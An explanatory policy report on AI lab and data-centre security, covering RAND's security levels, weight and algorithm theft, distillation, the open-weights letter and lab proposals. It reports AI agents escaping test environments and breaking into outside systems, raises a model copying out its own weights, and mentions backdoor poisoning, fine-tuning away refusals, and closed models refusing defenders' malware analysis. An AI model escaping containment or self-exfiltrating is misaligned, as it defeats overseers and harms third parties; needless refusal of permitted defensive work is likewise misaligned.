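# Calls for stronger security at AI labs and data centres: who makes them, what they ask for and how far they agree

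## What needs protecting at an AI lab, and from whom?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, investors, lab executives, safety researchers and public officials have argued that security at these companies is too weak, though many of them disagree about most other questions in AI policy. Some worry about a foreign spy copying a finished model, others about an engineer taking training methods to a competitor, and others about an attack on the buildings that house the chips.

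AI labs have always had a business reason to protect their technology. The newer argument is that the public also has a stake in their security. "Until recently, AI security was primarily a commercial concern," Sella Nevo said in a press release from RAND (2024), a nonprofit American research organisation. He added that as the technology becomes more capable, it becomes more important to keep it from people who would exploit it. Nevo is the lead author of *Securing AI Model Weights*, the study RAND was announcing, and much of the later debate uses its terms.

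### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. They determine what the model can do, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. RAND (2024) prioritised protecting weights over a lab's other assets, partly because weights are valuable and partly because they are easier to guard.

Model weights are valuable because a model costs far more to make than to run. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4, a 2023 model, and Google nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. These figures are now dated, but the gap remains. A thief avoids the training bill, the data collection and the research, but still needs suitable hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network that uses the weights. A skilled thief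 may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

A thief can also get around the developer's safeguards. A lab that sells access to a model can watch for abuse and close accounts, and it trains the model to refuse certain requests. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that neither protection survives a theft. The monitoring runs on the lab's own systems, and the thief can remove the refusals with some further training, known as fine-tuning.

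No one can recall a model file once it has leaked. Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, and in 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral uploaded Mistral's Miqu model to a public website. Mistral's chief executive could do little more than jokingly suggest that the uploader credit the company. Both models stayed in circulation, though Nevo regards the leaks as minor because Meta had been giving Llama to almost anyone who asked and Mistral had been lax with Miqu.

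A criminal group that stole the weights of a lab's best model could run it on rented servers and use it for fraud or malicious software, and the lab would have no account to close. A rival company would save itself a training run and could study the weights for hints of how the lab made them, though its gain would shrink as newer models came out. A state could secretly use the model in its intelligence services. Nevo thinks a theft might give a competing country years of advantage. He worries more about abuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released better ones. He was thinking mainly of biological weapons, though he granted in 2024 that nobody yet knew whether language models would make a real difference there.

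RAND's other reason for focusing on weights is more practical. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them and an alert defender has a fair chance of noticing if someone copies them out. Most people who work with a model never need to read the full file. Weights therefore receive attention partly because they are easier to protect, which does not mean that a lab's other assets matter little.

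### Algorithmic secrets

Algorithmic secrets are a lab's unpublished methods for training and running models, such as a better architecture, a way of cleaning data, or a technique for improving a model after its main training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the study of weights, cites an estimate of the combined effect of such methods. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor who stole a year's worth of improvements could match a result with roughly a third of the chips.

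A thief who steals a model's weights gets one finished model. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, though it doesn't provide a model to use immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's judgements of its answers. Somebody who had obtained this method before publication would have had an advantage in each generation of models that followed.

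A training recipe would not be as useful to each of the three thieves as the file would be. A criminal group has neither the chips nor the engineers to use the recipe, and could at best sell it. A rival lab has everything it needs to start using it right away. A state whose companies lack the best chips has a particular reason to want training methods, because better methods make up for weaker hardware.

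Secrets of this kind are also much harder to contain than weights. Experts at RAND's 2025 workshop said that some of the most valuable ones are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. In 2023, an intruder got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the technical details of the company's models. The intruder took no weight file, but know-how accumulates in forums like that. According to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, a Swedish account of reporting by the *New York Times*, the intruder obtained no logins to other systems, and OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI.

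A lab's other research results can be worth stealing too. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the US National Security Agency has warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption. It also notes that a joint statement by the agency and other US officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, reports that the discoveries include software that can break some of the encryption standards protecting finance, communications and national security information. A criminal group or state that stole such software could profit from it without having to train a model.

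### Training data and the data centre

Training data attracts less concern, at least as an object of theft. Labs scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they never had exclusive control of it. Skill in selecting and cleaning the data is scarcer, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count it among algorithmic secrets. A saboteur has more to gain from the data than a thief does. An attacker who poisons a training set by planting material in it might produce a model that behaves normally until some signal makes it misbehave. Security staff at frontier labs told RAND they worry that such a signal could make a model reveal the lab's own secrets.

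The data centre is itself a target, as well as the place where the model weights are stored. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips that China or Russia might want to steal from or disable. If armies, factories and power grids come to depend on AI systems, anyone who can shut down the data centre can shut them down too. A state would gain most from such sabotage, while a criminal group might only want a ransom.

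Data centres can also be attacked in ways that ordinary office security does not cover. An attacker can tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation, or measure a machine's electromagnetic emissions and power use to work out an encryption key. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich, who drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, suspect that today's AI chips are poorly defended against the second method, but say that proprietary designs make this hard for outsiders to check.

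### RAND's five security levels

Whether a lab is secure depends on who is attacking it, so RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. The definitions in the table come from the 2024 study, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept them unchanged in 2026.

| Level | Attacker | Resources behind one operation | Who belongs here |
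|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited security skills, several days, up to $1,000; no infrastructure or inside access | Hobbyists, and better hackers who try many targets at random |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000; own infrastructure, no inside access | Individual professionals, and skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, major infrastructure; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
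| SL4 | State attackers, routine operations | 100 specialists in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, a year, up to $10 million; legal cover and the means to intercept communications | Many intelligence agencies; the strongest states can run over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | State attackers, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with knowledge years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion; access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

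RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" all or most of its class of attacker, but claims only that an SL5 system could plausibly be said to do so. The scale matches each level of protection to a class of attacker. RAND does not tell any lab which level to reach, so somebody else has to decide which attackers matter.

RAND's estimates for one of the 38 ways of stealing weights it catalogued show how the classes differ. The method is to find and use an existing flaw in a company's machine-learning software. Against an average technology company with SL1 protection, RAND's experts gave an amateur less than a 20 percent chance of success and the most capable state more than 80 percent. These figures are pooled judgements from interviews with 32 specialists, not measured rates, and they are less reliable for stronger attackers. Some interviewees believed that ordinary good practice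 would stop anyone, and others that nothing would stop a top-priority state operation. Nevo rejects the first view outright and thinks the second is somewhat overstated. He concedes that much about the upper classes is guesswork, because so few of their operations become known.

SL3 should have kept the stolen file from the criminal group, and probably from the rival company, since RAND puts industrial espionage in the same class. Against a state, the lab would have needed SL4, or SL5 if the theft was one of that state's few top priorities. But a state can buy the weights from a gang or recruit an employee, so whoever ends up with them may be far more powerful than whoever took them.

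RAND groups employees with crime syndicates in SL3 only because defending against the two costs about the same, even though insiders start with the access that a hacker spends months trying to get. Nevo gives the example of a lab where 50 employees can copy the weights and the chief executive is 98 percent sure that each one is honest. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, which leaves about a 64 percent chance of a theft. The 98 percent is illustrative, but Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be that confident.

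### Theft, and four things that people confuse with it

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs routinely do it with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations, and TechInformed noted that none of the three labs had responded when it published. The attribution rests mostly on Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic uses the episode to argue for chip export controls it already supported.

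A rival that distils a model imitates it by using the lab's product, without obtaining the weights, so stronger protection for the weights would not stop it. The consequences can still resemble those of stolen weights. Anthropic, for example, expects illicitly distilled models to lose their safeguards. In 2024 RAND defined its subject as the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights and listed distillation among the routes of attack. Calling distillation theft therefore fits RAND's terms, but people who do so are asking for different defences from those that protect weights, such as checks on accounts and patterns of use.

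In an open-weight release, the developer chooses to publish the model's weights. The technical result resembles a leak, since anyone can run the file, remove its safeguards and keep it for good. That includes criminal groups, rivals and states, but also people with systems to defend. RAND holds that once weights are public, guarding the remaining copies is pointless, so the time to weigh the danger is before release.

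Misusing a model through a normal account requires no break-in at the lab. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* recounts cases that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025. One criminal used Claude to steal data and set ransom demands, another with little technical skill used it to build ransomware for sale, and North Korean operatives used it to get remote jobs at American technology companies by fraud. Because Anthropic kept control of the weights, it could detect these users and cut off their access. It could not do this to a criminal group running a stolen copy of the weights. The North Korean case is also relevant to theft, because a fraudulent hire at an AI lab would be an insider threat.

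In the remaining case the model itself acts outside its authorised limits. Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that Claude had broken into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that the company had meant to cut the model off from the internet, but an error left a connection open in a handful of 141,006 test runs. OpenAI's agents had earlier escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a repository for open models. (Hugging Face could not rely on an American model for the clean-up, so it used a Chinese open-weight one.) In both cases the lab failed to contain its own model, and nobody stole anything from the lab.

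The two problems would merge if a model copied its own weights out of the lab, a danger that *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists alongside theft by people. RAND graded its levels against human attackers, so a lab's SL rating doesn't measure how well the lab could contain a model. Some of the same controls, such as a cap on how fast data can leave a server, would plausibly slow a model down as well.

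## What have Marc Andreessen, Elon Musk and Tyler Cowen said?

Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, later left, and now runs its rival xAI. Tyler Cowen is an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution and hosts the podcast Conversations with Tyler. None of them belongs to the AI safety movement, so their support would show that the demand for better security at AI labs extends well beyond it. Andreessen and Musk have both said OpenAI would be easy to steal from. It is much less clear that either has asked anyone to fix this, and Cowen appears to have done neither.

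### The exchange of March 2024

Andreessen and Musk made their best-known remarks during a quarrel over Musk's new lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused the company of breaching its founding agreement, in part because it had stopped making its work open source. Vinod Khosla, an investor whose firm put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, defended the company on X. Andreessen replied that Khosla was "lobbying to ban open source". *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) recounts what followed.

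On 2 March Khosla asked Andreessen whether he would "open source the Manhattan Project". Khosla wrote that AI was more serious for national security than the project had been, because the United States was in an economic war with China that it had to win.

Andreessen took up the comparison the next day. He wrote that if AI in 2024 is like atomic technology in 1943, if America should handle it the same way, and if the danger is the Chinese Communist Party getting hold of it, then OpenAI should look like a weapons programme. It would have rigorous vetting and clearance of staff, constant internal surveillance, and hardened buildings with armed guards around the clock. Instead he saw "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". China could get in by many ordinary espionage methods, such as bribing the cleaners to plug USB sticks into laptops. He assumed that China had already penetrated every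 such American lab and was downloading all their research and code each night. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, quotes the last step of his argument: "The conclusion is obvious: OpenAI must be immediately nationalized."

Musk replied to the thread, "It would certainly be easy for a state actor to steal their IP." OpenAI did not immediately comment to either reporter.

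Khosla accepted the point about security. He wrote that national help against hackers should be "given and required" for all state-of-the-art AI, but that nobody should slow the work down, because enemy states were a far bigger danger. His wording covers both a service the government would provide to labs and an obligation it would place on them.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, sided with Andreessen in the larger dispute, which was about whether companies should be free to publish their models. Lab security came up because it bore on that question. LeCun wrote that nobody was asking to ban closed AI, but that some people were lobbying governments to ban or limit open-source AI, some of them citing military and economic security.

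### What Andreessen meant

Andreessen wrote in a follow-up the same day, "Of course every part of this is absurd." He said that AI was mathematics and had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. He argued that companies of every size, independent developers and open-source communities should be free to pursue it, and that nobody should nationalise AI companies, in law or in effect. Hetzner reports that Andreessen did not want the government to intervene, and that the thread was largely meant to show the folly of closed development and mock people like Khosla as "AI authoritarians".

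The thread is therefore a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that grants an opponent's premise in order to draw an unacceptable conclusion from it. Its steps are roughly these:

1. AI today is like atomic technology in 1943. (This is Khosla's comparison, which Andreessen grants for the sake of argument.)
2. The United States should keep such a technology as secret as it kept the Manhattan Project.
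3. OpenAI has nothing like that secrecy, and China is probably copying everything already.
4. The government must therefore take over OpenAI at once.
5. That conclusion is absurd, so the comparison in step 1 is wrong.

If the comparison fails, so does Khosla's stated reason for keeping advanced models closed. Andreessen does not ask OpenAI to hire guards or vet its staff in this argument. Press coverage blurred this point: Hetzner introduces Andreessen as someone worried about Chinese espionage, and Confino writes that Khosla agreed with Musk and Andreessen that the top firms need more rigorous security. Musk and Andreessen had said that OpenAI was insecure, but of the three, only Khosla, whom Andreessen was arguing against, had asked for a remedy.

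The reductio has a gap between steps 3 and 4. A government can set security rules for a private company, or help with its defences, without owning it. Private arms manufacturers have worked under such rules for decades. The argument therefore doesn't work against someone who wants labs to be closed, private and well guarded, and Khosla replied along these lines. Andreessen might answer that a lab under those rules would be a state company in all but name, and his objection to nationalisation "de facto" suggests that he would. But he would then have to make a separate case for how much state involvement is tolerable.

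The history of the Manhattan Project complicates the comparison for both men. As Hetzner recalls, Soviet spies got into Los Alamos, and what they stole helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb quickly. Armed guards and clearances did not stop a determined state, which in RAND's terms was an SL5 attacker. The precautions may still have been useful, because the project also had to keep out everybody less capable than Soviet intelligence.

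Unlike the other steps, step 3 came from Andreessen himself, not Khosla. His argument works only if it is at least roughly true, because there would have been no reason to take over OpenAI if it had been well guarded. The objections that Confino quotes are to the nuclear comparison, limits on who may develop AI, and nationalisation, not to the claim that the labs were poorly guarded, although "every part of this is absurd" could be read as withdrawing that claim too. Andreessen had also told the story of the cleaner and the USB stick on stage with Cowen that January, as a serious remark about software companies in general. He therefore seems to have really thought that the labs were easy to break into.

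It is harder to say whether Andreessen believed the rest, because the passage makes three claims of very different strength: that China could enter a lab easily, that it has entered all of them, and that it takes everything every night. He supported the first with a scenario. He presented the other two as an assumption and offered no evidence for them, such as an incident, an official's warning or an account from inside a lab. The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum gives some support to the claim that entry is easy, but a breach of one forum falls far short of showing that China copies everything every night.

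In January, when Cowen asked which countries would gain in importance, Andreessen said one could "quibble" over how much China invented and how much it followed or acquired from others. He put more weight on its large home market, its huge number of researchers and state support.

Andreessen's claim about access is also stronger than Musk's. Bribing a cleaner is cheap and doesn't take a state. If a cleaner with a USB stick was enough, the labs of early 2024 fell short even of SL3, and a competitor could have stolen from them too. Musk spoke only of a state actor. A lab that a state can easily steal from falls short of SL4 or SL5, which would be much less surprising in a young commercial company than falling short of SL3.

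Both men were also vague about what a thief would take. Andreessen wrote of "research and code", and Musk of intellectual property. A USB stick can easily hold a training recipe or a code base, whereas the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. The cleaner therefore better illustrates how algorithmic secrets might leak than how somebody would steal a finished model.

### Does open source make AI more secure?

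Andreessen's fullest statement on security is in a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), the transcript of his conversation with Cowen before an audience in Washington. The firm posted it on 13 March, ten days after the thread. Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* dates the recording to 30 January, so the conversation came before the quarrel with Khosla.

Cowen asked why open-source AI in particular was important for national security. Andreessen replied that the better way to secure software is to publish its source code (the text of a program as programmers write it), build it to stay secure even when attackers can read it, and let many outsiders look for mistakes. Some people used to think that a company should hide its code so that attackers could not search it for flaws. Over the last 30 or 40 years, he said, the field came to see this as a mistake,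 which it calls "security through obscurity". He argued that hiding the code does not remove the flaws, and that anyone who gets the code, by hacking or through a janitor at three in the morning, has a complete index of them.

This is a mainstream view of ordinary software, and cryptographers have held a version of it since the nineteenth century. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Publishing the design is safe because secrecy then depends on a short key, which the owner still guards and can change if someone steals it.

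Andreessen was talking about source code, and he did not mention weights. His condition for publishing code was that it shouldn't matter whether somebody has it once the program is running. It matters a great deal with weights, because an attacker who has them already has the model, whereas one who has read the source code of a bank's payment system still has to break into it. Labs keep source code secret mainly to prevent break-ins and copying, but they also keep weights secret to stop strangers from running the model without supervision, and publishing the weights cannot serve that purpose.

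Weights are also harder to inspect than source code. A programmer can read a line of code and see the error in it, but nobody can check billions or trillions of numbers one by one. Outsiders with the file can still test a model more thoroughly than they could through a paid account and look at its internal workings, so publication does help them find faults that the developer missed.

Repairing those faults is harder. A flaw in open-source software usually endangers the person running it, who therefore has good reason to install the fix. With a powerful model, the worry is often that the person running it wants to keep the flaw. A fraudster who has downloaded a model stripped of its refusals will not replace it with a safer version. SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) describes an existing shadow market in such models, which criminals use for fraud and phishing.

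Andreessen's argument does apply to the software that stores the weights, runs the model and controls who has access. This is ordinary code, and RAND lists flaws in machine-learning software among the ways to steal a model. A lab that relied on attackers not knowing how its servers worked would be making the mistake he describes. His argument is good advice on how to guard weights, but it is not a reason to stop guarding them.

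He made a second argument in the same conversation that supports open models more strongly. He told Cowen that people in cybersecurity were right to worry that AI would make attacks easier, but that every such threat calls for a matching defence, and defenders should be using AI too. If that's right, anything that gives defenders capable models has some value for security.

The clean-up at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave this some support. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SecureWorld that Hugging Face fell back on the Chinese model GLM 5.2 because the safeguards of closed models had blocked it from examining the malicious code. Krell said he had the same problem in his own work and still used an older Claude model because newer ones increasingly refused such material. A closed lab could also solve this problem by loosening its restrictions for vetted defenders, so the episode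 doesn't prove that the weights must be public. But it does show a drawback of closed models that Khosla's comparison with the atomic bomb leaves out, because AI models, unlike bombs, have peaceful uses for defenders.

### From Horowitz to the open-weights letter

Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz apparently goes further and thinks the labs never had a chance of keeping secrets. a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a summary of a podcast episode that the firm posted in April 2026, accuses the Biden administration of having "played Manhattan Project with closed models" while Chinese developers won over the world's open-source users. It also says that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that keeping secrets "was always a delusion". The wording is the firm's, and Horowitz may have put it more carefully.

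This claim about insiders relies on nationality instead of evidence. The summary mentions no employee who passed anything to Beijing. A spy service can also bribe or threaten people of any nationality, so the number of Chinese staff is a poor measure of the danger. The number of people who can reach a given secret matters more. Horowitz may not be far wrong about training methods, which hundreds of researchers need to know, but the claim is much weaker for weights, which few employees ever need to copy.

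Even if China does obtain everything, it doesn't follow that the labs lose nothing by publishing. A state that has stolen a model has good reason to keep it to itself, whereas publication would also give it to criminal gangs. China's access would, however, support a complaint about fairness close to the one a16z makes, that if models leak only to China, then China has the best American models and American start-ups do not. As a venture capital firm that funds start-ups, a16z has an obvious interest in this complaint, which is a reason to check it, and perhaps to ask for evidence of the leak, but doesn't make it false.

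The same idea reached a much larger audience that summer. In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said came close to the best American models on some benchmarks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of making it by distilling Anthropic's model Fable. SecureWorld notes that he gave no technical details or forensic evidence, and that several researchers doubted whether distillation alone could explain K3's abilities. American officials were meanwhile debating whether to restrict open-weight models.

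On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, used his first post on X to share an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", mostly for economic reasons: cheaper access, more competition and less dependence on a few suppliers. They also make a security argument close to the one Andreessen made to Cowen, but extend it to weights. They write that closed models are not safe by default because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They add that open-source software has shown that transparency can be more secure than obscurity, and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen the models.

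Unlike Andreessen in 2024, the signatories acknowledge where the analogy is weakest. They call the risks of open weights "real and distinct", and grant that a developer cannot control weights after release and that others' modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. Their case for safety depends on this argument, which is also Andreessen's second.

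The letter's signatories cite the chance that someone breaks into a closed lab as a reason to rely less on closed models, but they do not ask the labs to guard those models better. The closest they come is to say, in the context of distillation, that the authorities should use targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models. Their worry about "single points of failure" could equally support a demand for security, because if much of the economy depends on a handful of closed models, those models need strong protection for as long as the dependence lasts.

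Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the names of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing on the day of publication. Two of the three names soon appeared.

| Organisation | First edition, 24 July 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face | Signed | Still on the list |
| OpenAI | Absent | Signed on 26 July |
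| Google | Absent | Conflicting reports in late July; on the later list |
| Amazon | Absent | On the later list |
| SpaceX | Absent | Endorsed the letter at first; on the later list |
| Anthropic | Absent | Absent |

The later list comes from an edition of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* that Microsoft hosts. *Cui Bono*, a blog post on the commercial interests behind the letter, reports that the number of signatories grew from 25 to more than 270 within two weeks.

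Anthropic did not sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for capable models, whether or not their developers publish the weights. *Cui Bono* points out that the first two would protect Anthropic's own investment. Shivam reports in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that Anthropic does reject the letter's claim about security, disputing that openness inherently favours defenders.

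The letter concerns what a developer may choose to publish, so signing it does not imply opposition to guarding labs. OpenAI signed it while keeping the weights of its leading models to itself. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest cybersecurity companies, also signed. Someone can consistently believe that Meta should be free to release its weights and that OpenAI should be able to protect its own from theft. Khosla and Andreessen treated these two questions as one in 2024, which is partly why their exchange is easy to misread.

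### Musk's position

Musk's March 2024 comment was a reply to a post about OpenAI, which he had helped to found and was now suing. Hetzner treats his agreement as lending credence to Andreessen's suggestion that Chinese spies would find the lab a tempting target, but Musk gave no grounds for agreeing and had left OpenAI years earlier.

The remark also fitted Musk's lawsuit. If OpenAI could not keep its research from a foreign state, then its decision to stop publishing had kept the research only from the public. Andreessen was making a very similar argument. It is impossible to tell from thirteen words whether Musk meant this too, and he may just have been scoring a point against a rival.

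Musk's later statements favour openness. In July 2026 he wrote that the open-weights letter had his "full support", and SpaceX, his rocket company, appears on the later list of signatories. SecureWorld reported on 29 July that SpaceX had endorsed the letter without signing it, so the company probably signed after that. SpaceX also joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia formed on 27 July with Microsoft, IBM, Adobe and more than 30 other companies to develop and share open tools for AI safety and cybersecurity. Google and OpenAI, which had supported the letter, did not join the alliance.

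Shivam takes that split as a sign that the open-AI camp contains two commitments, one easy and one demanding. The letter's signatories asked the government to refrain from something, whereas members of the alliance are supposed to contribute research, code and models. SpaceX signed the letter and joined the alliance. Tools of this kind help defenders in general, and some might help a lab protect its servers, but alliance members don't have to commit to a particular standard for guarding weights.

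Musk does not say in any of these statements that labs must improve their security or that the government should make them do it. He can be cited in support of the view that OpenAI was vulnerable in 2024, but he is hostile to the company and gave no evidence. He also runs a frontier lab, xAI. A state that could easily steal from OpenAI would presumably have been tempted to try xAI too, but his reply to Andreessen did not mention that possibility.

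### Cowen's position

Cowen comes up in this discussion mainly because he interviewed Andreessen. He took it for granted in his question that open-source AI matters for national security. He didn't follow up on the answer about janitors and obscurity, and next asked what governments would find hardest to adjust to as AI progresses. That doesn't show he agreed with the answer, since he was on stage working through a short list of questions.

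Cowen (2024), in *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event*, reprints Andreessen's whole answer on open source on his blog, adding only that Marc "is always in top form". He may have chosen the excerpt because it persuaded him, but he would then have been agreeing with a case for publishing code. Andreessen's claim that software companies are easy to penetrate is only a premise of that case.

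The rest of Cowen's record is no more conclusive. He linked on his blog to the 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants far tighter security at the labs, in a post whose title mentioned security. That doesn't show that Cowen agrees, because the title describes the essay's subject and bloggers often link to things they don't endorse.

In May 2024 Cowen declared the AI safety movement dead. This doesn't show that he opposed stronger security at AI labs, because the movement had much broader aims, and a person can dismiss those aims and still want OpenAI to keep spies out. Khosla, for example, wanted the state to protect AI labs but didn't want AI development to slow down.

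In March 2026 Cowen also opposed nationalising AI companies. This agrees with what Andreessen meant in the thread, though not with what he literally demanded. His position rules out the most drastic way of securing a lab but leaves open milder ones, including government help and binding security rules.

He does not appear to have called, in his own words, for stronger security at AI labs on his blog, in his columns or in interviews, so he should not count as a supporter or an opponent of the demand.

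## What have Sam Altman and other lab heads asked for?

Unlike Andreessen and Musk, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for stronger security at AI labs. In a *Washington Post* article published on 25 July 2024, "Who will control the future of AI?", he listed four things that the United States had to get right and put security first. In a passage quoted by the news site Axios, he wrote that American companies need better cyberdefence and data-centre security to stop hackers from stealing "key intellectual property such as model weights and AI training data", and that government and the private sector can develop these measures together. He also called for many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on chip exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions for AI.

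### Security as a way to keep the lead

Altman argues for security as a way to protect the United States' lead in AI. In *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, Ma (2024) quotes his warning that authoritarian governments will spend enormous sums to overtake it. If they succeed, he says, they could force companies to share user data and use AI to build new cyberweapons. He concludes that the world must choose between a democratic and an authoritarian version of the technology, and that "there is no third option". Anyone who copies a leading model narrows the US lead, so guarding the model helps to preserve that lead.

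Altman's argument is about protecting America's lead, so the main threat is theft by a state. A criminal group with a stolen model would hardly threaten that lead unless it sold the model to a state, whereas Nevo's worry about misuse applies to any thief. A lab that followed Altman's argument would need SL4 or SL5, though he named no level. Algorithmic secrets matter especially in a race of this kind. Altman mentioned only weights and training data, but he gave them as examples, so he may have meant to include algorithmic secrets too.

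The demand for stronger security also doesn't depend on the stark choice between two futures. Someone who hopes for cooperation with China can still want OpenAI to tighten its security. Altman may hope for some cooperation himself, because one of his models for governing AI was the International Atomic Energy Agency, to which China and Russia both belong.

Altman was vague about obligations. In March, Khosla had wanted help against hackers to be "given and required". Altman's partnership includes the help but not the requirement. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* finds a general undertone in Altman's article that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

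Working closely with the security services has its own drawbacks. Weeks before the article, OpenAI had put Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, on its board's safety and security committee. Edward Snowden, who leaked the agency's secrets in 2013, responded by warning people never to trust OpenAI.

### OpenAI's six measures

OpenAI had published a more concrete list on 3 May 2024. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that model weights are difficult to protect because, unlike cryptocurrency keys, they can't be kept offline in a "cold wallet" and still be of much use. Customers and researchers need to be able to reach the servers that hold them. OpenAI proposed six measures on top of ordinary good practice.

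| Measure | What OpenAI had in mind |
|---|---|
| Trusted computing for AI chips | Chips prove that they are genuine, and weights stay encrypted until they reach a chip with permission to decrypt them |
| Network and tenant isolation | Sensitive systems can work without the internet, and neither the cloud provider's other customers nor its own engineers can reach the weights |
| Operational and physical security | Fortified buildings, constant monitoring, two-person rules and a ban on carrying storage devices in or out; research into remote "kill switches" that cut off a data centre or wipe its data |
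| Audits and compliance | Infrastructure providers pass audits against existing security standards and new ones written for AI |
| AI for cyber defence | Models sift through security records that are too large for human analysts |
| Resilience, redundancy and research | Controls overlap, so that the failure of one does not expose the weights, and researchers keep looking for ways around them |

The ban on storage devices would deal with Andreessen's example of a cleaner with a USB stick. OpenAI was less keen on air gaps, which physically separate a system from outside networks. It called the term "underspecified", since somebody always has to manage the machines and a public service has to be connected to the public. It preferred systems that can work offline where the task allows. It also admitted that the encryption technology for AI chips was new and might not succeed, and that the equivalent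 for ordinary processors had had flaws. It did not discuss the obvious risk that a saboteur could gain control of a remote kill switch and use it to disable the data centre.

Much of this work would fall to other companies. Chipmakers would have to build the encryption, while cloud providers would have to separate their customers, restrict their own technicians and submit to audits. OpenAI rented its computing power from such providers, so the list was partly a customer's requirements for its suppliers. That doesn't make the requirements wrong, because a spy could bribe a cloud provider's technician as well as one of OpenAI's. A month later, OpenAI outlined its own measures for protecting unreleased weights on its research supercomputers.

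Altman's third demand makes the first harder to meet. He wanted rules for the data centres that countries were racing to build, and OpenAI has since offered to build some with foreign governments. Each additional site that holds the weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. In its security policy for these projects, OpenAI accepts that some advanced models may be too risky for certain locations, and promises reviews before deployment.

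### What Anthropic has asked of government

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), published exactly a year before Altman's article, is clearer about who should do what. It argues that labs must protect their models far better than companies protect other commercial technologies. Anthropic wanted this protection to cover the research behind the models as well as the weights, including algorithmic secrets, which Altman did not mention.

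The main practice Anthropic recommended was two-party control, under which no employee has permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access asks a colleague, gives a business reason and gets access for a limited time. Anthropic wanted this rule to cover every system that labs use to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, and argued that even a small lab could manage it.

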